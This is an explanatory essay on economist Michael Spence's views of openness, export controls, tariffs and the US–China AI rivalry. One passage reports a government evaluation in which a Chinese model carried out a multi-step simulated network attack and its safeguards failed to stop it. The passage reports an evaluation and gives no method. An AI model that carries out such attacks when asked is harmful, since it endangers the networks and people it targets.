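# Michael Spence on global governance of AI and US–China technology rivalry

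## Who is Michael Spence, and why does he care about open technology flows?

Michael Spence (born 1943) is an American-Canadian economist and a former dean of Stanford's business school. He shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with George Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz for work on markets where one side knows more than the other. Spence developed a theory of signaling in which job applicants can use costly schooling to show ability that employers cannot observe directly.

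Spence's later work is mostly about how poor countries grow, and it explains his views on the US–China technology rivalry better than his prize-winning theory does. He argues that countries have escaped poverty by learning from abroad and selling abroad. He therefore worries about restrictions on the movement of technology, even where he accepts some of the reasons for them.

### What the fast growers had in common

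From 2006 to 2010 Spence chaired the Commission on Growth and Development, an independent group of 22 policymakers, academics and business leaders. The World Bank, the Hewlett Foundation and the governments of Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sponsored it. Its members included Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, and Zhou Xiaochuan, then governor of China's central bank.

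In its 2008 *Growth Report*, the Commission identified 13 economies that had grown by an average of 7 percent a year or more for at least 25 years since 1950. At 7 percent a year, an economy grows to more than five times its starting size in 25 years. The 13 were Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. According to the Commission, they all made full use of the world economy, kept prices and public finances reasonably stable, saved and invested a great deal, let markets allocate resources, and had capable governments.

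The method drew criticism at once. In *Everything old is new again* (2008), the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, complained that the Commission had chosen to study only these 13 and had equated good growth with rising GDP. The complaint about the sample matters more here, because a study of successful countries alone can't show how many others opened up, saved heavily, kept inflation down and still stagnated. Botswana and Oman are also poor guides for a country that has to rely on manufacturing, because Botswana had diamonds and Oman had oil. The finding does suggest that openness is close to a necessary condition, since none of the 13 grew that fast for that long while closed to the world economy, but it doesn't show that openness is enough.

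### Why openness matters in his account of growth

Two recent essays on Adam Smith, whose *The Wealth of Nations* turned 250 in March 2026, best explain the mechanism. Spence published *Adam Smith at 250* as a syndicated column in August 2025, and the Gulf Times carried it. *How to Promote the Wealth of Nations* (2026) appeared in the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

Spence starts from specialization, which Adam Smith called the division of labor. People and firms that concentrate on one task get better at it, spread their fixed costs over more output, and have more reason to look for improvements. But specialists need enough customers who can pay, so a village can't support a heart surgeon, and a small, poor country can't support a maker of machine tools. Smith called this limit the "extent of the market".

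The same limit applies to investment in new technology. In the 2026 essay, Spence argues that the return on an up-front investment rises in proportion to the size of the market and to the time before the next innovation displaces the product. As an illustration (the notation is not his), suppose a design costs F to develop, earns a margin m on each unit, and sells q units a year for T years. Ignoring interest, the investment pays off only if m × q × T is greater than F. Halving the reachable market halves m × q × T but leaves F unchanged, so some products that were worth developing no longer are.

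This problem is acute for a poor country, and in Spence's account the world economy eases it in two ways. Foreign customers can buy what people at home are too poor to buy, at least when the goods and services can be traded across borders. The country's firms can also use foreign technology, and learning to use it costs much less than inventing it. Once developing countries had access to foreign demand and technology, Spence argues, they could build on their comparative advantages and grow quickly.

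Spence explains what happens next inside the country with a model from W. Arthur Lewis, an earlier Nobel laureate who studied development. He described it in *We Are Entering a New Economic World*, a podcast that the Institute for New Economic Thinking recorded after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the model, a country without great natural resources begins with more workers on farms and in other traditional jobs than those jobs need. An export sector appears, usually in cities and usually in simple manufacturing and assembly. Workers move into it, each one produces more than before, and the economy grows. Wages lag behind productivity for a while because many other workers would take the same jobs. Eventually the surplus of workers runs down. Economists call this the Lewis turning point, and from then on growth has to come from innovation and better skills across the whole economy.

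Spence thinks China is well past that point. A country at the assembly stage can grow for years on old machinery and cheap labor, but after that stage most of its further growth depends on better technology. Restrictions on advanced technology therefore do more harm to China now than they would have done thirty years ago, although Spence did not draw this connection in the podcast.

In a November 2022 column, printed by the Gulf Times under the headline "Done with deglobalisation?", Spence argued that multinational corporations play a crucial part in diffusion, the spread of a technology across firms and countries after its invention. When governments impose inconsistent or contradictory rules, these companies face higher costs and more legal risk, and they invest less abroad. He therefore expected productivity and growth to suffer worldwide.

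Spence qualifies his case for openness by treating risk, along with market size, as a limit on specialization. A specialized economy can't change its pattern of work quickly, so it is badly exposed if a foreign market closes or a supplier stops shipping. In the 2026 essay, he writes that specialization depends on the extent of the market and on "the probability that it will remain accessible". A market that a government might close next year is worth less to an investor than a secure one of the same size.

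In the 2025 essay, Spence describes how this second limit came to matter. After the Second World War, trade opened and transport and communications improved, so the first limit loosened enormously. But safety nets, antitrust law and the other institutions that soften economic shocks remained mostly national. Workers in rich countries bore much of the disruption, and a political backlash followed. The pandemic, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and Donald Trump's return to the White House came next. Many governments now treat economic security as part of national security and are partly reversing specialization between countries. Spence says they are giving up productivity in exchange for more resilience and less risk. He expects the loss to be greatest for countries that generate little demand at home because they are poor or small. By that reasoning, China is far from the most exposed, because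 its domestic market is huge.

He has also conceded that both countries made mistakes in the earlier, more open period. In the podcast he said the United States had adapted badly to the shift in global supply and perhaps "should have been somewhat less open". He thought China had seen itself as a small developing country for too long, and that its handling of intellectual property and state-owned enterprises, forgivable at first, became an irritant as the country grew.

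Artificial intelligence complicates the Smithian picture. Specialization rests on expertise that is hard to acquire and pass on, but Spence wrote in 2025 that generative AI seems on course to supply expertise in almost any field, to anyone, very cheaply. If so, AI itself brings knowledge to poorer countries, and their terms of access to it matter more than the terms for most other imports.

### The chip rules of October 2022

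Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require a license for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the US controls discussed here. It keeps a list of controlled items and another, the Entity List, of foreign organizations that face special licensing requirements. It also regulates some goods made abroad and certain activities of American citizens and companies.

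On October 7, 2022, the bureau announced a much broader set of restrictions on China, which it summarized in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The part on computing power added certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the control list and required licenses for items bound for Chinese supercomputers. Some chips made outside the United States fell under the same restrictions.

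The other part dealt with China's ability to make such chips for itself. The bureau added certain manufacturing equipment to the control list. It also required licenses for items going to any factory in China that produced chips beyond these thresholds:

- logic chips, the kind that do the computing, at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less;
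- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Officials would presume denial of license applications for factories owned by Chinese companies and decide case by case for factories in China owned by multinationals. American citizens and companies also needed a license to support advanced chip production at certain Chinese plants. The equipment restrictions took effect the same day, the limits on American personnel on October 12, and the controls on advanced chips and supercomputers on October 21.

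The bureau justified the rules by saying that China used these chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, and to commit human rights abuses. But advanced chips also have civilian uses. The factory thresholds depended on what a plant could make, regardless of its customers, so they also covered civilian production.

*Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (Branstetter, 2024) distinguishes the 2022 controls from ordinary sanctions, which governments normally impose to change another country's conduct and lift when that conduct changes. The controls were meant to inhibit the development of China's technological capabilities. Branstetter also explains how Washington could attempt this when little of the world's chip production takes place in the United States. The industry is a clear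 example of the specialization Smith described. American firms concentrate on design, design software and manufacturing equipment; "foundries" such as Taiwan's TSMC make chips that other firms have designed; and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips. Foundries cannot easily do without American software and equipment, so the threat of withholding them gave the US government leverage over factories abroad, though it still needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

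Spence's November column was partly a response to these rules. He wrote that few people objected to the United States investing more in key technologies, or even to bringing some production home. But many feared that the "sweeping new restrictions" marked a shift from broadly constructive strategic competition, in which each country tries to build its own strength, to a zero-sum contest. He did not call for scrapping the controls, and he thought a full reversal was unlikely for goods important to national security. He was also hopeful that month about relations between Washington and Beijing, though his hope did not last.

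### Posts and affiliations

Spence holds positions at institutions in both the United States and China, and at an investment firm. Readers may want to weigh these positions when judging his views.

In the United States, he is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, lists him as a distinguished visiting fellow. He held both positions by May 2019, when General Atlantic (2019), a growth equity firm that buys stakes in expanding companies, announced that he had joined as a special advisor. By May 2021 he was a senior advisor there, and General Atlantic (2021) made him chairman of its new Global Growth Institute, which publishes research on entrepreneurship and growth.

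Spence co-chairs the Commission on Global Economic Transformation with Stiglitz. The Institute for New Economic Thinking set it up in 2017 with support from a Canadian research center. The institute's announcement, *Nobel Laureates to Co-Chair Independent Commission on Global Economy*, describes a wide brief, from inequality and climate change to trade and new technology. The members included James Manyika, then director of the McKinsey Global Institute, and Yu Yongding, a former member of the Chinese central bank's monetary policy committee. At the launch, Spence singled out rising inequality and the effect of digital technology on jobs and skills.

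He has a long connection with the Asia Global Institute at the University of Hong Kong. In January 2021 he was co-chairing its advisory council with Victor Fung, according to China-US Focus. The institute's notice of his 2026 essay lists him as chairman of its advisory board.

Spence's closest tie to a Chinese technology company is his seat on the academic committee of Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou that studies the digital economy. The academy says that Alibaba Group, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company, initiated it in June 2018 and that it operates independently, but Caixin's *Alibaba Think Tank Dispels Closure Rumors* (2023) describes it as owned by Alibaba. There is less evidence about its funding. KrASIA's *Alibaba Group's Luohan Academy has opted for a "six pence" approach*, an adaptation of a Chinese social-media feature, traces the early funding to Ant Group,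 Alibaba's financial affiliate.

It isn't entirely clear what became of the academy after 2023. *Alibaba closes social science institute*, by Zhou Xin in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the company had decided to shut it. The academy's head, Chen Long, denied this. According to Caixin, he said that Alibaba would absorb some of the work and that a new non-governmental organization would take over the research on the digital economy. In the spring of 2024, Project Syndicate, which distributes Spence's columns, still listed his committee seat in its author note.

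Newspapers do not always list all of Spence's affiliations. Gulf Times listed Stanford, Hoover and General Atlantic under his November 2022 column on the chip restrictions, but not Luohan Academy or the Asia Global Institute.

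## How did his outlook on the US–China split change between 2022 and 2026?

### From a possible turning point to "no obvious off-ramps"

In November 2022 Spence thought the United States and China might pull back from a split. By April 2023 he expected a partial one.

In his November 2022 column, Spence found hope in four international meetings that month: summits in Cambodia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the United Nations climate conference in Egypt. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met, and Spence thought the two sides seemed ready for more constructive talks. He also saw European leaders resisting Washington's approach to China. Emmanuel Macron had warned against dividing the world into blocs, Mark Rutte wanted the Netherlands to decide for itself about advanced chip technology, and Olaf Scholz had just visited Beijing. Spence wrote that people might one day see the month as a turning point.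 But he thought that talk of cooperation couldn't make up for a lack of trust, and that Xi's calls for openness lacked credibility while China showed solidarity with Russia.

Others were gloomier at the time. The economist Nouriel Roubini warned that "the new Sino-American cold war is getting colder by the day" in *Thucydides's Trade Trap*, Project Syndicate's round-up of commentaries after the Indonesian summit.

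Spence had moved much closer to that view when he wrote *Destructive Decoupling* for Project Syndicate in April 2023. He now expected a "substantial, though not complete" decoupling. Washington kept adding restrictions and was pressing other countries to join in, partly by threatening sanctions. The war in Ukraine had brought Europe and the United States back together, which weakened the European resistance he had counted on in November. Xi had visited Moscow and reaffirmed his partnership with Vladimir Putin. Spence thought both men believed the West wanted to keep their countries down, and that recent American policy seemed to confirm this belief. Beijing's new economic plans put stability and self-reliance first, and Spence called their economic logic sound because China's economy was about 80 percent the size of America's and its home market could replace some foreign demand.

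Most of these facts, including the chip rules, the war and China's closeness to Russia, predated the November column. His view of the two governments' intentions changed more. He now believed that both had accepted the split and were building it into their policies.

Spence didn't expect anyone else to stop the split between the United States and China. He thought many emerging economies knew that a divided world was against their interests but lacked the power to change the two countries' incentives. India might have that power someday, "but not yet". Europe was large enough to resist, but it was not fully integrated and depended on others for energy. International institutions were too beholden to their rich shareholders to argue strongly for openness. Inside the United States and China, political pressure or outright repression silenced many dissenters, and leaders ignored others. He therefore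 saw "no obvious off-ramps".

### The split as a non-cooperative game

Spence described the relationship as "a largely non-cooperative game". In game theory, a game is non-cooperative when the players can't make binding agreements, so each does what is best for itself given what it expects the other to do. Spence didn't put numbers on it, so the payoffs below are invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is the benefit to the United States, and the second is the benefit to China.

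| | China stays open | China restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stays open** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States restricts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China stays open, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by restricting trade and 3 by staying open. If China restricts trade, the United States gets 2 by restricting and 1 by staying open. The United States therefore restricts trade regardless of what China does. China faces the same choice and also restricts. Each gets 2, although both would have gotten 3 by staying open.

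Trade economists have a standard reason why restricting trade might benefit a country. Ossa and Redding (2026), in *The Economics of Tariffs*, explain that a large country can use tariffs to get better prices on world markets, but that every country can end up worse off if they all try it. The hoped-for gain from restricting advanced chips is mostly military and strategic, so it is much harder to measure.

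The result can change if the two countries play repeatedly. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that they will play again, and that each stays open until the other restricts, then restricts forever. Staying open is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, compared with 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ) for restricting now, so staying open is at least as good when δ is at least 1/2. Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time can therefore keep trade open without a treaty, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

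In a single round of this game, trust alone wouldn't help, because the United States would gain by restricting even if it were certain that China would stay open. But if restricting against an open partner is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the lost sales outweigh the strategic gain, each side does best by matching the other. Staying open is then better when a side thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so distrust by itself can produce the split. This version fits Spence better, because he wrote of a "mutual distrust equation" and had called in November for ways to build confidence.

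Neither version describes a zero-sum contest. If Washington counts every Chinese gain as an American loss, no outcome is better for both countries, so neither trust nor repeated dealing can produce one. This is why the shift he warned about in November 2022 would matter so much.

### From fragmented supply chains to slower growth

Spence expected the damage from the split to begin with lower supply elasticity, meaning that production would expand less readily when demand rose. Extra demand mostly raises output when companies can buy from anywhere, but it pushes prices up more when governments close off some suppliers.

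Suppose, for illustration, that demand rises by 3 percent at current prices, and buyers cut their purchases by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. If producers raise output by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, prices go up by 1 percent and output by 2 percent. If they raise output by only half a percent for each 1 percent rise in price, prices go up by 2 percent and output by 1 percent.

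Global supply had helped hold down inflation for years. Without that help, Spence argued, central banks have to control prices alone, by raising interest rates until people and firms spend less. Higher rates strain a financial system that got used to very low ones, and they make government debt more expensive. For a government whose debt equals its country's annual GDP, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 1 percent of GDP a year.

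Barriers to technology slow its spread, so productivity growth, already falling, is unlikely to recover. Spence thought the move to clean energy would also suffer. He estimated that it needs an extra $3 trillion to $3.5 trillion in investment and didn't believe countries could raise it without working together.

The direction of each step is plausible, but Spence didn't estimate how large the effects would be. He also named other causes of the same trouble, including aging populations and heavy debts, so high interest rates alone can't confirm his account. The first step may also be weaker than he assumed. Pinelopi Goldberg, a Yale economist and former chief economist of the World Bank, pointed out in the Taipei Times (2023) that Trump's first-term tariffs reduced trade between the United States and China while many other countries exported more. If trade mostly shifts to other countries,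 supply becomes more expensive but not nearly as rigid.

### Rodrik's different diagnosis

Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, shares Spence's fear of a US–China split but not his regret about the end of the earlier, more open period. He set out his view in *The Global Economy's Real Enemy Is Geopolitics, Not Protectionism* (September 2023).

Rodrik argued that the trade agreements of the previous thirty years were less about removing barriers than about writing rules, and that the rules favored banks, drug companies and multinationals. He thought governments had neglected workers, struggling regions, public health and the climate, so he welcomed Biden's industrial subsidies and made-in-America provisions as a correction. He cited as a precedent the decades after 1945, when governments kept far more control over industry and finance. Rich countries and the East Asian "tigers" grew quickly in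 that period, even though the tigers' exports faced much higher barriers than developing countries' exports face today.

This is awkward for Spence, because the economies usually called the tigers (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) are all among the Growth Commission's 13 success stories. They needed foreign customers but evidently didn't need very low barriers. Rodrik conceded that his precedent is limited, because the Soviet bloc had only a small place in the postwar world economy, whereas China has such a large one that a real break with it would hurt everyone. He wrote that if the world economy does become inhospitable, it will be because the United States and China mismanaged their rivalry.

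Goldberg replied that Rodrik couldn't separate the two so neatly. In her account, Trump's first tariffs led Americans to see trade with China as a zero-sum game, the pandemic made that view respectable, and the invasion of Ukraine then turned it into a case for decoupling. The order of events fits her account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which China's growing strength alarmed Washington and led to both the tariffs and the security measures.

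Spence is closer to Rodrik than his regret suggests. He doesn't object to industrial policy itself, and both men worry most about policies meant to hold China back.

### A milder tone in late 2023 and 2024

In UBS's *Where China and the US can underwrite world progress together* (2023), Spence said, "I tend to be an optimist." He still thought decoupling was harmful and trust had eroded, but he now stressed how much the two countries could do together, especially in science and on climate change. He saw the larger obstacle in Washington as the risk that politicians would attack any cooperation as soft on China. The setting may have encouraged a hopeful tone, since the interviewer was the head of investments at UBS's asset-management business and Spence also spoke favorably of investment opportunities in China.

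A year later, he was more resigned about the past and more specific about what he wanted to preserve. In *Interview With Michael Spence*, which the Chinese finance think tank CF40 posted in November 2024, he predicted that supply chains built purely on efficiency would not return. Even without political tension, he said, pandemics, wars and climate shocks would give companies reason to diversify. He also said that governments had always restricted military technology, but the list of sensitive technologies had grown because many civilian digital tools had turned out to have military uses.

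Spence accepted some restrictions but asked governments to limit them. He warned that people were using national security "as an excuse for protectionism". He used the US CHIPS and Science Act to distinguish good policies from bad ones. He considered its research funding a beneficial kind of strategic competition and thought its support for domestic factories addressed a real weakness. He counted denying technology to China as a third part of the act, although the main controls came from separate Commerce Department rules.

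Spence expected slow growth until about the end of the decade, then possibly a much better period if governments kept protectionism in check and digital technology brought the expected benefits. He also said emerging economies were right to refuse to side with either power, whereas in April 2023 he had mainly stressed how little they could do.

### The tariffs of April 2025

On April 2, 2025, Donald Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on nearly all trading partners, with 34 percent for China. In a column carried by the Taipei Times, Spence responded that the era of interdependence driven entirely by efficiency "is over", though he thought the pandemic, wars and security fears had ended it before Trump returned to office.

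Spence expected the United States to suffer the most damage. Every other country would face new barriers in one market but could still trade with the rest of the world. American consumers and companies would face tariffs on imports from everywhere, and American exporters would probably face retaliation. Mexico and Canada were very exposed because they sell so much to the United States. China was only moderately exposed and had a large home market.

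He also doubted that tariffs would shrink the US trade deficit of about $1 trillion. Foreigners want to hold American shares, bonds and dollar reserves. To accumulate them, the rest of the world has to sell more to the United States than it buys. As long as that demand lasts, a tariff on Chinese goods will mostly move the deficit to other countries.

Spence thought the loss of trust could outlast the tariffs. Canada had few defenses, and European leaders had concluded that they could no longer rely on the United States for their security. Washington would therefore find it harder to organize joint action later, presumably including on China.

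By May he was calmer about the short run. In *The Economic Consequences Of The Trump Administration's Policies* he noted that imports equal only about 14 percent of US GDP and that deregulation might encourage investment. He cited International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that put the loss of growth at 0.9 percentage points for the United States, 0.6 for Canada and China, and 0.3 or less for the main economies of continental Europe. He left out Mexico, which he had described a month earlier as very highly exposed. He still thought the long-term effects would be larger and only partly reversible.

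Spence's view of who could act changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025. By 2025 he expected Europe, China and the larger emerging economies to keep a system of shared trade rules going without American help. According to Zhou, Liu and Tan (2025), in *Nobel economist*, a report in the state-run China Daily, he said this would have been impossible 25 or 30 years earlier, when emerging economies were smaller. Their growth over those decades can't explain why he changed his mind in two years, but he was also considering a different question. In 2023 he was asking whether others could persuade the US and China not to split, and in 2025 he was asking whether they could carry on without the US, with China as a partner.

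### How his tariff forecasts turned out

The tariffs Spence analyzed in early April didn't last. Baldwin (2026) recounts in *When Trump Met Escalation Dominance* that Trump cut them to 10 percent for most countries within a week, after markets fell. Spence's forecasts can therefore be tested only against a milder policy.

The IMF's successive forecasts of growth in 2025 give a rough measure. The American figures come from Fortune (2025), and the world figures come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) and its account of earlier revisions.

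| Date of forecast | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| July 2025 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| October 2025 | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The IMF cut its world growth forecast by 0.5 percentage points in April and had restored 0.4 points by October. For the United States, it had restored only 0.2 of the 0.9 points that Spence cited, which supports his claim that the country would suffer more than most. However, the American loss is smaller when measured against the IMF's forecast from October 2024, before Trump's election. That forecast put US growth in 2025 at 2.2 percent, which makes the shortfall just 0.2 points.

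Spence was wrong to expect widespread retaliation. China did retaliate, but most countries did not. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook October 2025 Update* listed this among the reasons the damage was limited, along with exemptions, trade deals and companies rushing to import goods early. Spence was right that other countries would keep trading with each other. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, found that world trade held up better than expected in 2025, partly because of heavy investment in AI.

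Spence had predicted a short-term jump in prices but declined to forecast inflation beyond that. Prices rose less than many had expected, but in *Global Economic Outlook Shows Modest Change Amid Policy Shifts and Complex Forces* (2025) the IMF noted that American growth was weaker and inflation higher than it had projected a year earlier. Weaker growth and higher inflation are the usual signs of a supply shock, the mechanism Spence had described.

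There is less evidence about the trade deficit. According to the commentator Muhammad Asif Noor, China's trade with the United States fell sharply in 2025, but its surplus with the world reached a record $1.19 trillion as exporters sent goods elsewhere. Spence expected this kind of rerouting, but these figures don't show what happened to the total American deficit.

Some economists think the United States could gain from tariffs. In an article in the Oman Observer, Rodrik explains the reasoning of Stephen Miran, a former Trump adviser. Miran argues that because the United States buys so much, a tariff at the right level pushes down the prices foreigners charge, so they pay much of it. Rodrik accepts the mechanism but objects that the gain comes at everyone else's expense. In *The US as the world's robber baron* (2026), he compares the policy to the conduct of Gilded Age monopolists, so his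 support for domestic priorities has limits. Spence said little about this possible gain in his April analysis, which is a weakness, especially since so few countries retaliated.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, rejects growth as the only test of trade policy. In *Trade theory must catch up with tariffs*, he argues that the founders of the postwar trading system gave security and sovereignty as much weight as prosperity. Spence doesn't answer that argument with his growth forecasts, but he comes closer with his point about trust, because alliances are part of American security.

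It is too early to judge the long-run forecasts. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* attributed the economy's resilience partly to temporary relief. Gita Gopinath, the IMF's former chief economist, warned in the Financial Times article *Don't be fooled — everything has changed for the global economy* that the damage wouldn't stay muted.

### From the "old playbook" to the Iran war

Spence told investors in Shenzhen that "the old playbook is gone" in a conversation with the founder of a firm that invests in China, published as Primavera Capital's *Can AI write a New Code for a "Perma-Crisis" World* (2025). He said globalization had partly reversed but was still going, and he called the tariffs' effect on China "real but not fatal". For 2026 he expected the American economy to weaken, China to recover and Europe to stay flat. In January 2026, at a Davos dinner hosted by the finance arm of the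 Chinese company Tencent, he rejected the idea that trade was collapsing. He reasoned that the United States is only a quarter of the world economy and that the other three-quarters were carrying on, according to Zhang (2026) in *'Trade Is Not Falling Off,' Nobel Prize Winner Michael Spence Says*.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Geldard (2026) wrote for the World Economic Forum that the meeting brought markets "cautious relief" but no basic change in policy. Goldberg, in the Taipei Times (2026), was more encouraged, taking its cordial tone as a sign that both leaders recognized how much their economies still depended on each other. *Nobel Laureate Michael Spence on China-US relations, AI and global monetary system* (2026), the Asia Global Institute's summary of Spence's interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, likewise describes relations as pragmatic, if unconventional.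 None of this contradicts Spence's 2023 forecast of a partial split, though it makes the relationship look less hostile than he had feared.

By then a war between the United States and Iran worried him more. At a Tsinghua University finance forum that month, in a conversation that appears in EqualOcean's *Survival Rules for Turbulent Times* (2026), he described higher real interest rates, rising public debt and weaker growth, much as he had in 2023. But oil had passed $100 a barrel, so some of the pressure clearly came from the war rather than the US–China split. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, who became the IMF's economic counsellor in 2022, argued two months later in The Straits Times' *The world's superpowers are scrambling for an edge* (2026) that tariffs and wars are connected symptoms. If he is right, the two causes are hard to separate even in principle.

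Spence admitted at the forum that he had not predicted the wars, only that shocks would become more frequent and severe. He thought AI might offset part of the damage by raising productivity, but he didn't know by how much or how soon.

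## Can the United States hold back China's technology, and does leading at the frontier decide the outcome?

Spence opposes broad technology restrictions partly because he thinks they won't work. He made that argument most directly in two interviews for Chinese audiences. In 2025 he added that the benefits of AI depend more on how widely people use it than on who builds the best models.

### Racing and blocking

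In *Competition for Good*, Body (2022) interviewed Spence for China's Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business. Spence saw nothing necessarily wrong with the United States and China both competing to be at the frontier, the most advanced level of a technology. He thought the rest of the world would gain from their breakthroughs, provided neither country blocked the flow of technology. He also said it would be "close to impossible" for the West to hold China back, because the people who develop new technologies keep little of their work secret, so there are many "exchanges and leaks".

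In October 2023, the month Washington tightened its chip rules, Spence told the state-run China Daily that denying China access to technology wouldn't stop its progress, though it "would slow China down slightly" (Zhou, 2023, *Nobel laureate*). He expected China to overcome the delay because it had a strong AI community, with several companies already building large language models. He worried more about other countries, which might lose access to technology because of a quarrel between two large ones.

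The argument that technology leaks works better for ideas than for chips, because two labs can use the same training method at once but not the same chip. Spence also expects restrictions to slow growth everywhere, but if technology leaks so easily that nobody can hold China back, restrictions shouldn't do much harm to the rest of the world either. He can hold both views if restrictions make learning slower and more expensive without preventing it, which is close to what defenders of the controls believe.

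### Can the defense exception stay narrow?

Spence makes an exception for defense. He told Body that governments should keep restrictions on military technology to a minimum. That principle is much harder to apply to an advanced AI chip than to a missile part, because the same chip can train a model to read medical scans or to pick out targets.

The models are dual-use too. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders, but the model's safeguards didn't stop the attempts.

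Since officials can't sort chips by purpose, they have to restrict buyers or quantities. A ban on sales to the Chinese military is narrow, but civilian companies can pass chips or models on to the military. A limit on large quantities spares most ordinary businesses but also restricts AI labs whose work is mainly civilian. Washington can therefore have a narrow exception only if it accepts that some civilian computing power will end up helping the Chinese military.

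The US government has not accepted that. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin complains that controls meant for a few sensitive items now reach chips, lithography machines, design software, memory and chemicals. Spence warned about this kind of spread, but he offers no test for deciding which uses of a chip are essential to national security.

### The strongest case for controls

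The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defends the export controls in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), but expects them to "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. Serious defenders of the controls agree with Spence that the United States can't stop China, so his claim doesn't refute their case. They disagree with him about how long the controls will delay China and how much that delay is worth.

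Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) describes the goal as limiting China's total computing power for AI, rather than preventing any particular model. Labs need chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models. The American advantage should also grow over time, because the controls set a fixed performance limit while American labs keep buying better chips.

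More efficient methods don't remove an advantage in computing power if everyone can copy them. Suppose American labs have five times as much computing power as Chinese labs, and a Chinese lab publishes a method that gets twice as much from each chip. Once both sides adopt it, the ratio is still five to one.

But a large lead in computing power may amount to a short lead in time. CSIS cites estimates that computing resources for AI grow 4.6-fold a year and that better methods add a threefold improvement, for a combined gain of about 13.8-fold a year. At that pace, a fivefold gain takes about seven months, so a lab with a fifth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's present position in that time. This assumes that both labs grow equally fast. If controls slow the follower's growth, the delay gets longer every year.

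CSIS adds that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, couldn't meet demand after 2022, so chips that didn't go to China mostly went to American customers. That benefits the United States, but it only moves chips from one country to another, so it isn't evidence against Spence's point that the world gains from new technology and not from obstruction.

The controls could have several effects, and each needs its own evidence.

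| Possible effect | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Stopping China | Chinese labs never reach levels that American labs reached years earlier. |
| Delaying China | Chinese labs miss release dates for lack of chips, or fall further behind when Washington cuts off a source of supply. |
| Spurring substitutes | Chinese chips improve, and output grows, faster than they would have without controls. |

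A small gap between the two countries' models rules out the first effect but not the second. CSIS thinks China might already have overtaken the United States without the controls. If so, even a narrow American lead would mean the controls had worked, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

### DeepSeek and its chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. Many people took it as proof that US export controls on AI chips had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made the stronger claim that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, and that the controls might be speeding up China's progress.

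DeepSeek is a poor test of the controls, because it could buy very good chips legally. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. Washington didn't ban the H800 until October 2023.

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours to train V3, the model that preceded R1. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. This covered only the final training run, which 10,000 chips could finish in about 12 days, and left out the earlier experiments. CSIS cites an outside estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

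CSIS also disputes the argument about scarcity, since American labs were pursuing efficiency too and DeepSeek's parent company had done so before the controls existed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Spence was right about the strength of China's AI researchers, but Liang's estimate suggests that the controls put Chinese companies at more than a slight disadvantage.

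### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap vary widely. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks both countries' best models with an index that combines many tests. Caixin Global (2026) reported a comparison from Stanford's AI Index.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
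| DeepSeek's own results, as interpreted by CAISI | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Graylin | Leading models in early 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Caixin Global | Performance of top models | 2.7 percent |

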